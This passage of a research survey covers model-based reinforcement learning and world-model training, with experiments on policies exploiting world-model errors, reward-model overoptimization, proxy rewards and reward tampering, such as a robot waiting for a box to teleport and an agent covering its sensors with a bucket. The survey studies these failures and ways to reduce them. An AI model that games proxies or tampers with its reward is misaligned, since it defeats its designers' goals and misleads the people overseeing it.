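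Sims and colleagues argue that the result applies to every method with such a penalty, because these methods all become the same procedure when the penalty is zero. But that procedure uses short rollouts, so the argument is weaker for MOReL, which uses rollouts of up to 500 steps. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that learned models are already very accurate on the main benchmarks. On a task that is harder to model, errors in the dynamics could matter as much as errors in the values.

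### NEUBAY and long rollouts

RAVL uses short rollouts and conservative value estimates. NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), by Ni and colleagues, instead uses long rollouts and does not penalise uncertainty.

They use a two-armed slot machine to explain why an agent might want to avoid such penalties. All the records come from the first arm, which pays half the time. A sufficiently cautious agent always pulls this arm, because its models disagree about the other one. Suppose a less cautious agent tries the unknown arm ten times out of 100 and then settles on whichever arm seems better. If the unknown arm pays 20% of the time, this agent can expect about 47 payouts, compared with 50 for the cautious agent. If it pays 80% of the time, the less cautious agent can expect close to 80.

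NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. It uses one model throughout each imagined rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from earlier results which version it is in and adjust its behaviour. It can adapt in the same way in the real environment. The policy maximises its average return over all the models, whereas a fully pessimistic method would maximise return under the worst one.

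Long rollouts are useful only if the model's errors don't grow too large. NEUBAY normalises the features inside each network, which limits how much the predicted state can change in one step. Without this limit, predicted states on a half-cheetah dataset began to diverge after about 10 steps. NEUBAY also stops a rollout when its models disagree more than they do about any recorded state and action. Disagreement was a good indicator of prediction error on the same dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

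With this rule, rollouts were often very long. Ni and colleagues looked at 23 tasks whose real runs could last 1,000 steps. In 21 of them, the rollout length at the 75th percentile was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000.

The NEUBAY experiments used 33 datasets in four groups. The first two groups contain 21 of the datasets and share the same three robots, which run, hop and walk. In the Adroit group a simulated hand manipulates objects, and in the AntMaze group a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The comparison scores below are for the best competing method in the first two groups and the best competing model-based method in the other two.

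| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY's average | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It didn't have the best average in any of the four groups. On one walker dataset it raised the record from 95.5 to 106.4, but the standard deviation across six training runs was 23 points. These results show that a method without explicit pessimism can compete with pessimistic ones, but they don't show that it generally beats them.

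NEUBAY's success depended heavily on the dataset. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies. Among datasets from middling policies, it was one of the best on 5 of the 7 that covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of the 15 that covered a narrow range.

The clearest evidence for long rollouts comes from changing the stopping rule. NEUBAY normally stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in any of the records. Lowering that threshold to the 99th percentile of the records reduced its average score on the D4RL movement tasks from 80.1 to 45.1, and lowering it to the 90th percentile reduced the score to 22.5. On many datasets the score dropped almost to zero, while the agent's value estimates rose far above the returns it achieved. The effect was much smaller in AntMaze, with averages between 32.7 and 43.2 on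 the four tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero.

Other changes had less consistent effects. With 5 models instead of 100, the D4RL average fell to 65.9. Removing the policy's memory lowered it only to 75.8 and slightly raised the NeoRL average, so adapting to the real environment doesn't explain most of NEUBAY's success on movement tasks. A small uncertainty penalty made little difference on average, but the right setting raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring such penalties where safety is critical.

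### Why longer rollouts can reduce errors

NEUBAY's results are consistent with the simulation lemma and the safe horizon, according to which looking further ahead requires a more accurate model. Both concern the effective horizon, which for γ = 0.99 is 100 steps whether rollouts last 5 steps or 500. Rollout length determines how much of the future the model predicts and how much the value function estimates.

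After a rollout of H steps, the agent's estimate consists of H imagined rewards plus γ^H times the value of the last state. If that value is wrong by E, it adds γ^H · E to the error. With γ = 0.99, this is about 95% of E after 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues use this calculation to explain why long rollouts reduce overestimation. Their formal bound leaves out errors in the model, because it compares the agent's estimate with the correct value inside the model.

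If the imagined reward at step t can be wrong by eₜ, the total error is at most

e₀ + γe₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · e_(H−1) + γ^H · E.

One more imagined step adds an error of up to γ^H · e_H, but reduces the last term by γ^H · (1 − γ) · E. The extra step therefore lowers the limit as long as

e_H < (1 − γ) · E.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward error starts at zero and grows by 0.001 per step. If the error E in the value of the last state is 20, lengthening the rollout from 5 steps to 200 lowers the bound on total error from 19 to 8.6, and rollouts longer than about 200 steps raise it again. If a cautious value function keeps E down to 2, longer rollouts help only up to about 20 steps. This explains how short rollouts can work well in a pessimistic method but fail without the pessimism.

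The calculation assumes that E is the same wherever a rollout stops, but in practice it will vary. It also assumes that reward errors grow slowly. A policy that finds an imagined jump worth a large reward breaks this assumption, and a longer rollout gives it more chances to find one. To guard against this, NEUBAY stops a rollout where its models disagree, but the models may agree on a false prediction. Rollouts also stop early where records are scarce, so the unreliable value of the last state keeps most of its weight. That could contribute to NEUBAY's poor results on narrow datasets, though Ni and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty estimates are the weak point.

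A penalty can also make long rollouts safer. ADM-v2, a method from Ni and colleagues, uses a penalty and runs its model for the full length of an episode, up to 1,000 steps. Long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could lower performance when it was weak.

These experiments do not contradict the theorems, because the theorems guarantee a result for the worst state and action, while a benchmark measures average success on a few tasks.

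### What simulated benchmarks leave out

A simulator only approximates the physical world. If the learned model has copied an error in the simulator's physics and a policy exploits it, the imagined returns will match those measured in the simulator, but the policy will fail on a physical robot. The usual movement tasks also give an agent the positions and speeds it needs, which a robot with a camera has to infer. Later world models such as Dreamer 4 learn from video instead.

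The experiments also provide little evidence about proxy optimisation. A simulator can calculate the reward from the robot's actual position, so the agent can't stage a picture or turn a camera to raise its score. NEUBAY and many similar methods also receive the exact rule for when an episode ends. A policy could do well on all of these benchmarks and still tamper with its reward on a robot where tampering is possible.

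Average scores can also hide rare failures. A robot that gets the maximum score in 99 runs and falls down the stairs in the hundredth still averages about 99% of the maximum.

Even the offline results usually depend on real trials. Ni and colleagues followed common practice by choosing two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset, based on tests of finished policies in the true environment. A hospital couldn't do this without trying several unproven policies on patients. Ni and colleagues suggest using the learned models to choose the settings instead, but the hospital would then be using those models to check for their own errors.

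## Experiments with policies trained inside generative world models

Physics simulators poorly model many things a robot may have to manipulate, such as a soft handle, a crumpled towel or a scoop of peanuts, so researchers also train policies inside large generative models that have learned from recordings. A video model takes the latest camera images and a short series of motor commands, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds with more commands, and the cycle repeats until the imagined attempt ends. A second network, or an extra output of the video model, scores the result. For agents that work with text, a language model can similarly generate the replies of a program or a game.

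*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a long task inside a world model. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and never played the actual game during training. Reaching a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground.

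Like Ha and Schmidhuber's model of Doom, Dreamer 4 predicts compressed codes for the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Only a small part of the recordings has to include actions and rewards. The agent first imitates the recorded players and then practises in imagined rollouts. In the actual game, it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Finding one is a very long task, so the world model must have been roughly right about every stage. But these successes don't rule out exploitation, because a policy that wastes some of its time on loopholes in the world model can still find a diamond occasionally.

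### The box that moves by itself

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies exploited a video world model. The experiments trained an arm to push a T-shaped block into place, a four-legged robot to push a cube into a football goal, and a humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Each policy learned from scratch inside a world model, without starting from imitation, so nothing kept its movements close to human demonstrations.

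For the humanoid, the researchers recorded 16.5 hours of varied, unstructured movement and trained a video model on it. They also trained a reward network on human labels to identify which images belonged to a proper demonstration of the task. The policy learned to get high rewards without grasping anything. In one imagined rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

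This is the same failure as the jumping box, but in a trained system with a real robot. The fault is again in the transition model, not the reward.

Amigo and colleagues corrected the model by running the exploiting policies on the physical robot, where the recordings contradicted exactly the predictions that the policies relied on. After each round, they fine-tuned the video model on all the data so far and trained a new reward network. Seven rounds each produced between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings, for a total of 4.4 of the 20.9 hours in the final training set. People also searched for weak spots by moving around inside the generated scene in a virtual-reality headset.

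Running an exploiting policy is an efficient way to find errors in the world model because it exposes those that would change the robot's behaviour. A person recording random movements might spend hours improving predictions that no policy would use. However, the method requires running a policy known to be wrong, which is harmless when a robot waves its hand near a box but could be dangerous when correcting a model of traffic.

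The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials on the physical humanoid. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7, but ten trials are too few to distinguish the two. Images of imagined rollouts before and after the correction show that the box stopped teleporting, but they can't show how much the correction contributed to the final success. A policy trained in the same corrected world model with PPO, a common model-free learning method, succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials, so an accurate model was not enough by itself.

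PPO also exposed a fault in the reward on the four-legged robot. The reward network gave 1 for pictures that looked like the task in progress and 10 for pictures of the cube in the goal. With short training episodes, the policy repeatedly approached the cube and backed away from it to collect the rewards of 1. Doubling the length of the episodes helped. This reward hacking does not require anything impossible to happen in the imagined pictures, so more recordings of how cubes move would not have prevented it.

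### Models that have seen too much success

Robot recordings are usually made to demonstrate a task, so most end in success. A video model trained on them has few examples of failure. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a robot arm with five kinds of task, including opening a book, erasing marks and scooping snacks into a bowl. They took motor commands that the robot had already carried out, replayed them in the world model and compared the predicted outcome with the real one.

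In 50 clips where the robot touched an object, it succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures, to the training data reduced this number to 1. The retrained model showed 4 of the 30 successes as failures, up from 2, but its total errors fell from 13 to 5.

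Such errors strongly affect what a policy learns. In VLAW, the policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each kind of task, a judge model selects those that look successful, and the policy learns to imitate them together with its real successes. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts would succeed in reality, and the judge always correctly identifies whether an imagined attempt shows success. At the error rates above, the world model trained on demonstrations would show about 66 successes, of which 28 were genuine. The corrected world model would show about 30, of which 26 were genuine, raising the share of genuine successes among the selected attempts from 42% to 88%.

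Near-misses are particularly hard to predict, because a gripper that closes just beside a cup looks almost the same as one that closes around it. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that video models often show the robot holding the object in these cases. They therefore collected near-misses, partly by shifting the target position of a working controller. About 50 successes and 50 failures on a new task were enough to adapt a model already trained on other tasks. They also made the video model predict success or failure from the same internal codes it uses to generate images.

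With both changes, the outcome in the imagined video matched the real outcome in 90% to 92% of cases on two simulated tasks and in the physical setting. The figure fell to between 68% and 80% without the success prediction, and to between 54% and 66% without the near-misses. A model that always showed success would score 50% if half the test cases were failures.

A separate judge can add its own errors. When Liu and colleagues showed the generated videos to Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, its judgements matched the real outcomes in 84%, 58% and 84% of cases, compared with 88%, 90% and 94% for the built-in prediction. A policy trained with such a judge could exploit errors in the videos, in the judge's assessment of them, or both.

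Even with better data, the policy from the first round of training exploited the world model. In a task where a robot arm had to push a cube into a dustpan, the policy learned to move in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they attribute it to the world model's inaccuracy about such movements, so it is also model exploitation. They recorded the policy's behaviour on the physical robot, added the recordings to the training data and repeated the process. Success on the task rose from 40.0% after the first round to 53.3% after the second.

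### The same amount of data, used differently

Recordings from the real environment are expensive, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number of them. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The main test was LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose simulator stood in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 recorded attempts from the simulator for each group of ten tasks. The policies started from a single demonstration per task.

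| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, which treats the world model as a plain simulator | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WoVR limits the damage from hallucinations in three ways. Its video model always takes the first frame of the attempt as input, which stops the scene from drifting. Some imagined rollouts start from a recorded moment close to where the policy usually fails, so the model has less to predict before the decisive contact, much as with short rollouts in simulated control. Finally, after a first stage of training, WoVR runs the improved policy in the real environment and refits the model to the policy's behaviour there.

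The comparison with WMPO doesn't isolate these measures, because WoVR also uses a video model with about four times as many parameters. Tests on two of the four task groups help separate the causes. WMPO averaged 66.6% on these groups, while WoVR reached 75.8% with only 1,500 recordings and no refitting, and 82.5% with the full method. More than half of WoVR's advantage therefore remained without refitting, and could come from the larger model, the steadier picture or the later starting points. When every rollout started from the beginning, the full method's score fell to 79.7%.

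The most informative test varied which policy collected the data. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised the average from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Since the amount of data was the same, the difference comes from recording the situations that the improved policy gets into. This supports the reasoning behind the seven rounds on the humanoid, although the improved policies here were not chosen for exploiting the world model.

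Long tasks remain difficult. WoVR succeeded on about a third of them, and WMPO brought no improvement. Liu and colleagues left long tasks out of their policy training because their generated video became too blurry after about 300 frames. The differences are smaller when the starting policy is already good. With full demonstrations, the starting policy succeeded 88.1% of the time, and WMPO raised this to 92.4% and WoVR to 96.0%.

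### Exploiting errors or suffering from them

During WoVR's training, success in imagination could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. The two agreed better after the researchers refitted the world model. The growing gap might mean that the policy was learning to exploit the model's errors, or that it was really improving and had reached situations for which the model had little data. In the second case, the errors would still affect the policy, but it would not have learned to exploit them.

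One way to separate these explanations is to count false successes, which are real failures that the model shows as successes. Suppose the model shows 5 in 100 of the starting policy's real failures as successes, but 40 in 100 of the trained policy's. The rate may have risen simply because the policy moved into unfamiliar situations. To test this, an experimenter can train another policy to the same level directly in the real environment and replay its failures in the model. If the model also shows 40 in 100 of those as successes, unfamiliar situations explain the increase. If it shows only 10, training inside the model has selected for behaviour that the model wrongly shows as successful.

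Without that control, the best evidence for exploitation is behaviour that makes sense only inside the model, such as a humanoid keeping its hand away from the box and waiting for the box to move to it. The policy that moved in front of the cube is a similar case, though the evidence is a description of a few rollouts rather than a count of how often this happened.

The 11 failures that VLAW's model showed as successes are evidence that the model was too optimistic from the start, not that a policy had exploited it. The robot had carried out those commands before they were replayed in the model, so no policy had adapted to the model's errors. WMPO's policy also seems to have been hindered by model errors on long tasks rather than to have exploited them, since its success rate was 13.8% both before and after training. A policy that had learned to exploit those errors would probably have got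 worse.

If errors in the world model merely degrade a policy's performance, retraining the model on recordings of the places the policy visits should fix most of them. But if optimisation steers the policy towards errors, it may find another as soon as the designer has corrected the first, so the designer has to repeat the process and keep checking against reality.

### Where hallucinations occur

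Designers would prefer to find a world model's errors before a policy exploits them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, occurring in situations that are rare in the training data. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model, following Dreamer 4's design, on 200 of the tasks. Because they controlled the data and had the simulators, they could compare each imagined result with the true one.

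They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual.** The model misrepresents the present picture before predicting anything. For example, it may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised.** The model largely ignores the action. Shuffling the actions between rollouts hardly changes its accuracy, so it generates plausible video but is useless for choosing what to do.
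- **Scene-diverging.** The imagined scene departs from what is physically possible, as when the ball in the game Pong teleports back into play after a point.

For four tasks, Hansen and Wang mapped how often each position of an agent or object appeared in the data and compared this with a signal of hallucination. The signal was strongest at the edges of the region the data covered.

One signal of prediction error comes from turning a predicted code into a picture and then back into a code. If the second code differs a lot from the first, the picture is probably unlike anything the network has learned to represent. Another signal measures how much a prediction still changes in the last steps of generation, and a third measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. All three need correction for movement, because they rise in any fast scene. In about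 9,000 sequences not used in training, each signal tracked the rollout's actual error.

The same idea suggests two remedies. Hansen and Wang sampled every task equally during training, because the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. This lowered all three signals and made rollouts more accurate. They also sent an agent to collect data where the signals were high, and could adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 real attempts.

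Data coverage explains the other robot results only if it includes outcomes as well as situations. VLAW's model was trained on many grasps but few failed ones. A model can also be wrong where data is abundant, as was the one trained on an operator who used the quick grip only on light boxes. A model's uncertainty doesn't always reveal its errors either. Amigo and colleagues compared their large video model with a much smaller one on the humanoid's task. The spread of the small model's predictions was only about 28% of its actual error, compared with 67% for the large model. Policies trained with the small model alone failed in every physical trial on all three robots.

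Hansen and Wang test on recorded behaviour, which is easier than monitoring a policy during training. A policy that earns more reward by avoiding warnings may find errors that trigger none, just as a policy can exploit an error shared by every member of an ensemble.

*MEND* (2026) finds that a few of the patches into which a model divides a scene account for a disproportionate share of the error. The contact between a finger and a handle might take up two patches out of hundreds. A mistake there would barely change the average error over the whole picture, even though that contact determines whether the box is lifted. *MEND* proposes finding the bad patches and correcting them while the model is running, without retraining it.

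### Giving less credit for doubtful successes

Instead of correcting the pictures, a designer can trust them less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to give each short piece of imagined video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. They then replaced the reward R with

(1 − α · H) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, an imagined success with a score of 0.5 is worth 0.85 instead of 1.

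The network's scores were checked against human judgements of 50 video clips, 18 of which contained hallucinations. Given one clip with a hallucination and one without, the network ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so 31% of the time, worse than chance. In this small sample, therefore, good image quality did not indicate that the world model was right.

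On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The same procedure without the score reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from training in the world model. The score raised success by 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. With a stronger penalty (α = 1), the score raised success on the third group by 2.2 points.

HaWMPO's mild penalty on hallucinated successes has the most effect when the policy can already succeed without hallucinations, and the least when a hallucination is its only way to earn reward. The method runs eight imagined attempts as a group, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt succeeds through a hallucination and the other seven genuinely fail, earning 0, the successful attempt gets a training signal of 2.47 whether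 its reward is 1 or 0.7, because the division cancels the penalty. If one of the other seven instead succeeds genuinely and earns 1, while the hallucinated success earns 0.7, their signals are 1.96 and 1.21, so training strengthens both but favours the genuine one.

### Results on physical robots

Several of these studies ended with trials on physical robots, where a policy cannot succeed by exploiting errors in a world model. The table gives success rates before and after training in a world model.

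| Study | Task | Trials | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amigo and colleagues | Humanoid lifting a box | 10 | Trained from scratch | 80% |
| Jiang, Zhou and colleagues | Precise arm, three tasks | 90 | 51% | 80% |
| Jiang, Zhou and colleagues | Less precise arm, three tasks | 90 | 16% | 29% |
| Liu and colleagues | Arm placing a cup | 30 | 13% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Arm pushing a cube | 30 | 27% | 53% |
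| Chen and colleagues | Humanoid, two tasks | 40 | 68% | 80% |

Every policy improved, so the policies gained more from training in the world models than they lost to the models' errors. Some differences between methods are small, however. On Chen and colleagues' humanoid, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and a version of WoVR in 29. They describe the result as preliminary.

Part of the improvement may also come from the extra recordings rather than practice in imagination. Guo and colleagues tested this on their physical arm. VLAW raised success by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, while a policy that only imitated its own real successes, from the same number of real attempts, improved by 27.6 points. Imagined practice therefore added 11.6 points, which is useful but less than a third of the total.

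### Language models as the environment

A language model can simulate the environment in which a language agent fixes a program, books a flight or plays a text adventure. It reads the agent's command and writes a reply, either after training on the task or with some examples to follow. This avoids building and running the real environment. But ordinary software keeps track of what has happened and applies the same rules every time, whereas a language model has to infer the current state and the rules from the text so far.

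In 2026, a language model simulating a text game rejected one of the agent's actions but still awarded ten points for it. In ordinary game code, one condition would normally decide both whether an action works and whether it earns points. Here the model correctly left the game state unchanged but gave the wrong reward. The agent went on to try similar actions, which makes this a case of exploitation and not just a bad prediction, although a single case can't show how common such behaviour is. Keeping score with ordinary code would remove this loophole, but that is harder for a task such as customer service, where success depends on the conversation.

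Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, avoid simulated replies. They observe that a language agent often does much better at a task when it can read a record of its earlier attempts, but loses this advantage without the record. They wanted to train the improvement into the network without running the agent again.

One option was to let a teacher, an agent with the record, act in a simulated environment, and to train a student without the record to copy it. Errors would build up over such rollouts, as they do in video, so Gou and colleagues cut each rollout to a single action. The teacher reads the record, looks at a situation from one of the earlier attempts and chooses what to do. It then moves on to the next recorded situation, so nothing has to predict how the environment would respond.

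Without access to the record, the trained student solved 51.4% of 749 software tasks, compared with 5.3% before training and 8.0% after ordinary training on the same recordings. An agent that could read the record solved 76.4%. In six text adventures, also without the record, the student's score rose from 18.5 to 43.8, close to the 45.6 of an agent with the record. Reinforcement learning in the real environments reached only 17.7% on the software tasks and 29.9 in the text adventures, despite using 9.6 and 57.2 times as many attempts, respectively.

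A student trained this way can't exploit a simulator's errors, because there is no simulator, but it can still copy the teacher's mistakes. The recorded reply is always a response to the action the agent originally took, so there is no record of what the teacher's choice would have led to.

In two other projects, Simia-RL and Qwen-AgentWorld, language agents trained in simulated environments did as well as or better than agents trained in the real ones. A simulator can't be more accurate than the environment it copies, but it can take fewer resources to run, which allows more practice, and it can offer more varied situations or more helpful error messages. The comparison also depends on how many attempts each method is allowed. In WoVR, practice in imagination beat practice in the LIBERO simulator by 69.5% to 44.6% when both methods had 2,500 recorded attempts, though unlimited attempts in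 the simulator might have reversed the order.

An agent can also get a good final score while exploiting some of the simulator's errors, because it can learn a useless trick alongside many useful habits. EnvSimBench more directly tests the fidelity of the simulators themselves. For training, though, the kind of mistake matters as well as the average fidelity. Suppose a simulator replies correctly to 99% of commands and awards undeserved points for the other 1%. An agent that tries 1,000 different commands will find about ten that earn undeserved points, and training will make it use them more often. If the mistakes were confusing replies that earned nothing, the simulator would have the same fidelity, but the agent would have no reason to repeat those commands.

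## Experiments on learned rewards and reward tampering

A policy can overfit to a learned reward just as it can to a learned transition model. The most precise measurements of this come from language models. Developers of chat assistants often train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

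### True reward that rises and then falls

Measuring how far this training goes wrong requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these choices. They then optimised answers against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

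They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely an answer is under the new policy than under the old one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

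best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when the proxy is used to choose from about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

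Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, so in reinforcement learning the true reward rose for longer and reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the true reward substantially. Making the policy larger did not increase exploitation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

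The optimiser's curse alone can't explain why the true reward falls, since with independent, normally distributed errors a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so when extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

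Collecting new comparisons during training should help, as it did with video world models. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of optimisation over k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · ln k to the true reward. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

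The experiment also can't detect mistakes in the gold model itself. For example, the gold model might give high scores to answers that only look right, as the human judges did with the robotic claw in front of the camera.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy has learned from M comparisons and has a divergence of K from the original policy, its average gain in true reward is at most

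σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm by about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling corresponds to choosing among about ten times as many answers.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to a question. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(ln M) and ln M fit the peak true reward almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of its variation, while a curve based on √M explained 80.3%. The results for the larger proxies favoured √(ln M) more clearly.

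If this pattern holds, making optimisation safer by collecting more comparisons would take a very large number of them. √(ln M) grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The formula gives an upper limit on the possible gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls after its peak. Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers instead of training a policy, and left tests with trained policies and human judges to later work.

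### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

A proxy can also fail because nobody considered the behaviour that scores highest on it. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars are rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. This is sensible under ordinary driving, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

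The paper's remedy is to optimise the proxy but penalise the policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and G the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair by the base policy's, averaging these ratios with the new policy's frequencies as weights, and subtracting 1. If r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and G = 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations.

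G cannot exceed the square root of χ², which is 0.5 in this example. With r = 0.8, the formula guarantees an improvement once the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest possible proxy gain for its divergence. With r = 0.2, the policy has to achieve 98%, so the guarantee is of little use for a weak proxy. The formula guarantees nothing if the policy does something the base policy never does.

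Developers of chat assistants usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities instead. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by this measure, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the policies reach reveals the difference. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence also penalises visits to states that are rare under the base policy more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.001%, this adds about 0.07 to a KL divergence over states but about 10 to χ².

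The experiments trained policies in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
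| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, policies did better than the base policy in all five environments, but the gains varied greatly. In the insulin environment, the gain was 86% of what training on the true reward achieved, while in pandemic control it was only 11%. A policy that must stay close to the base policy can't improve much if good behaviour is very different from what the base policy does.

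For chat answers, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. In separate experiments with chat answers, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. Calculating the strength suggested by the theorem also requires some knowledge of the true reward, because it depends on the correlation r.

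### Buckets, boats and absent supervisors

The tomato gridworld comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments that each have a reward the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designer wants. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. In the original version, it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. In another environment, a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn as much by going back and forth over one tile as by completing laps.

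Using the bucket is reward tampering because it changes the observations that determine the reward, while the boat's trick is reward hacking. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to earn the visible reward but scored badly on the hidden one, as expected, since they had no mechanism for telling the two apart. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because the agent has no way to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler.

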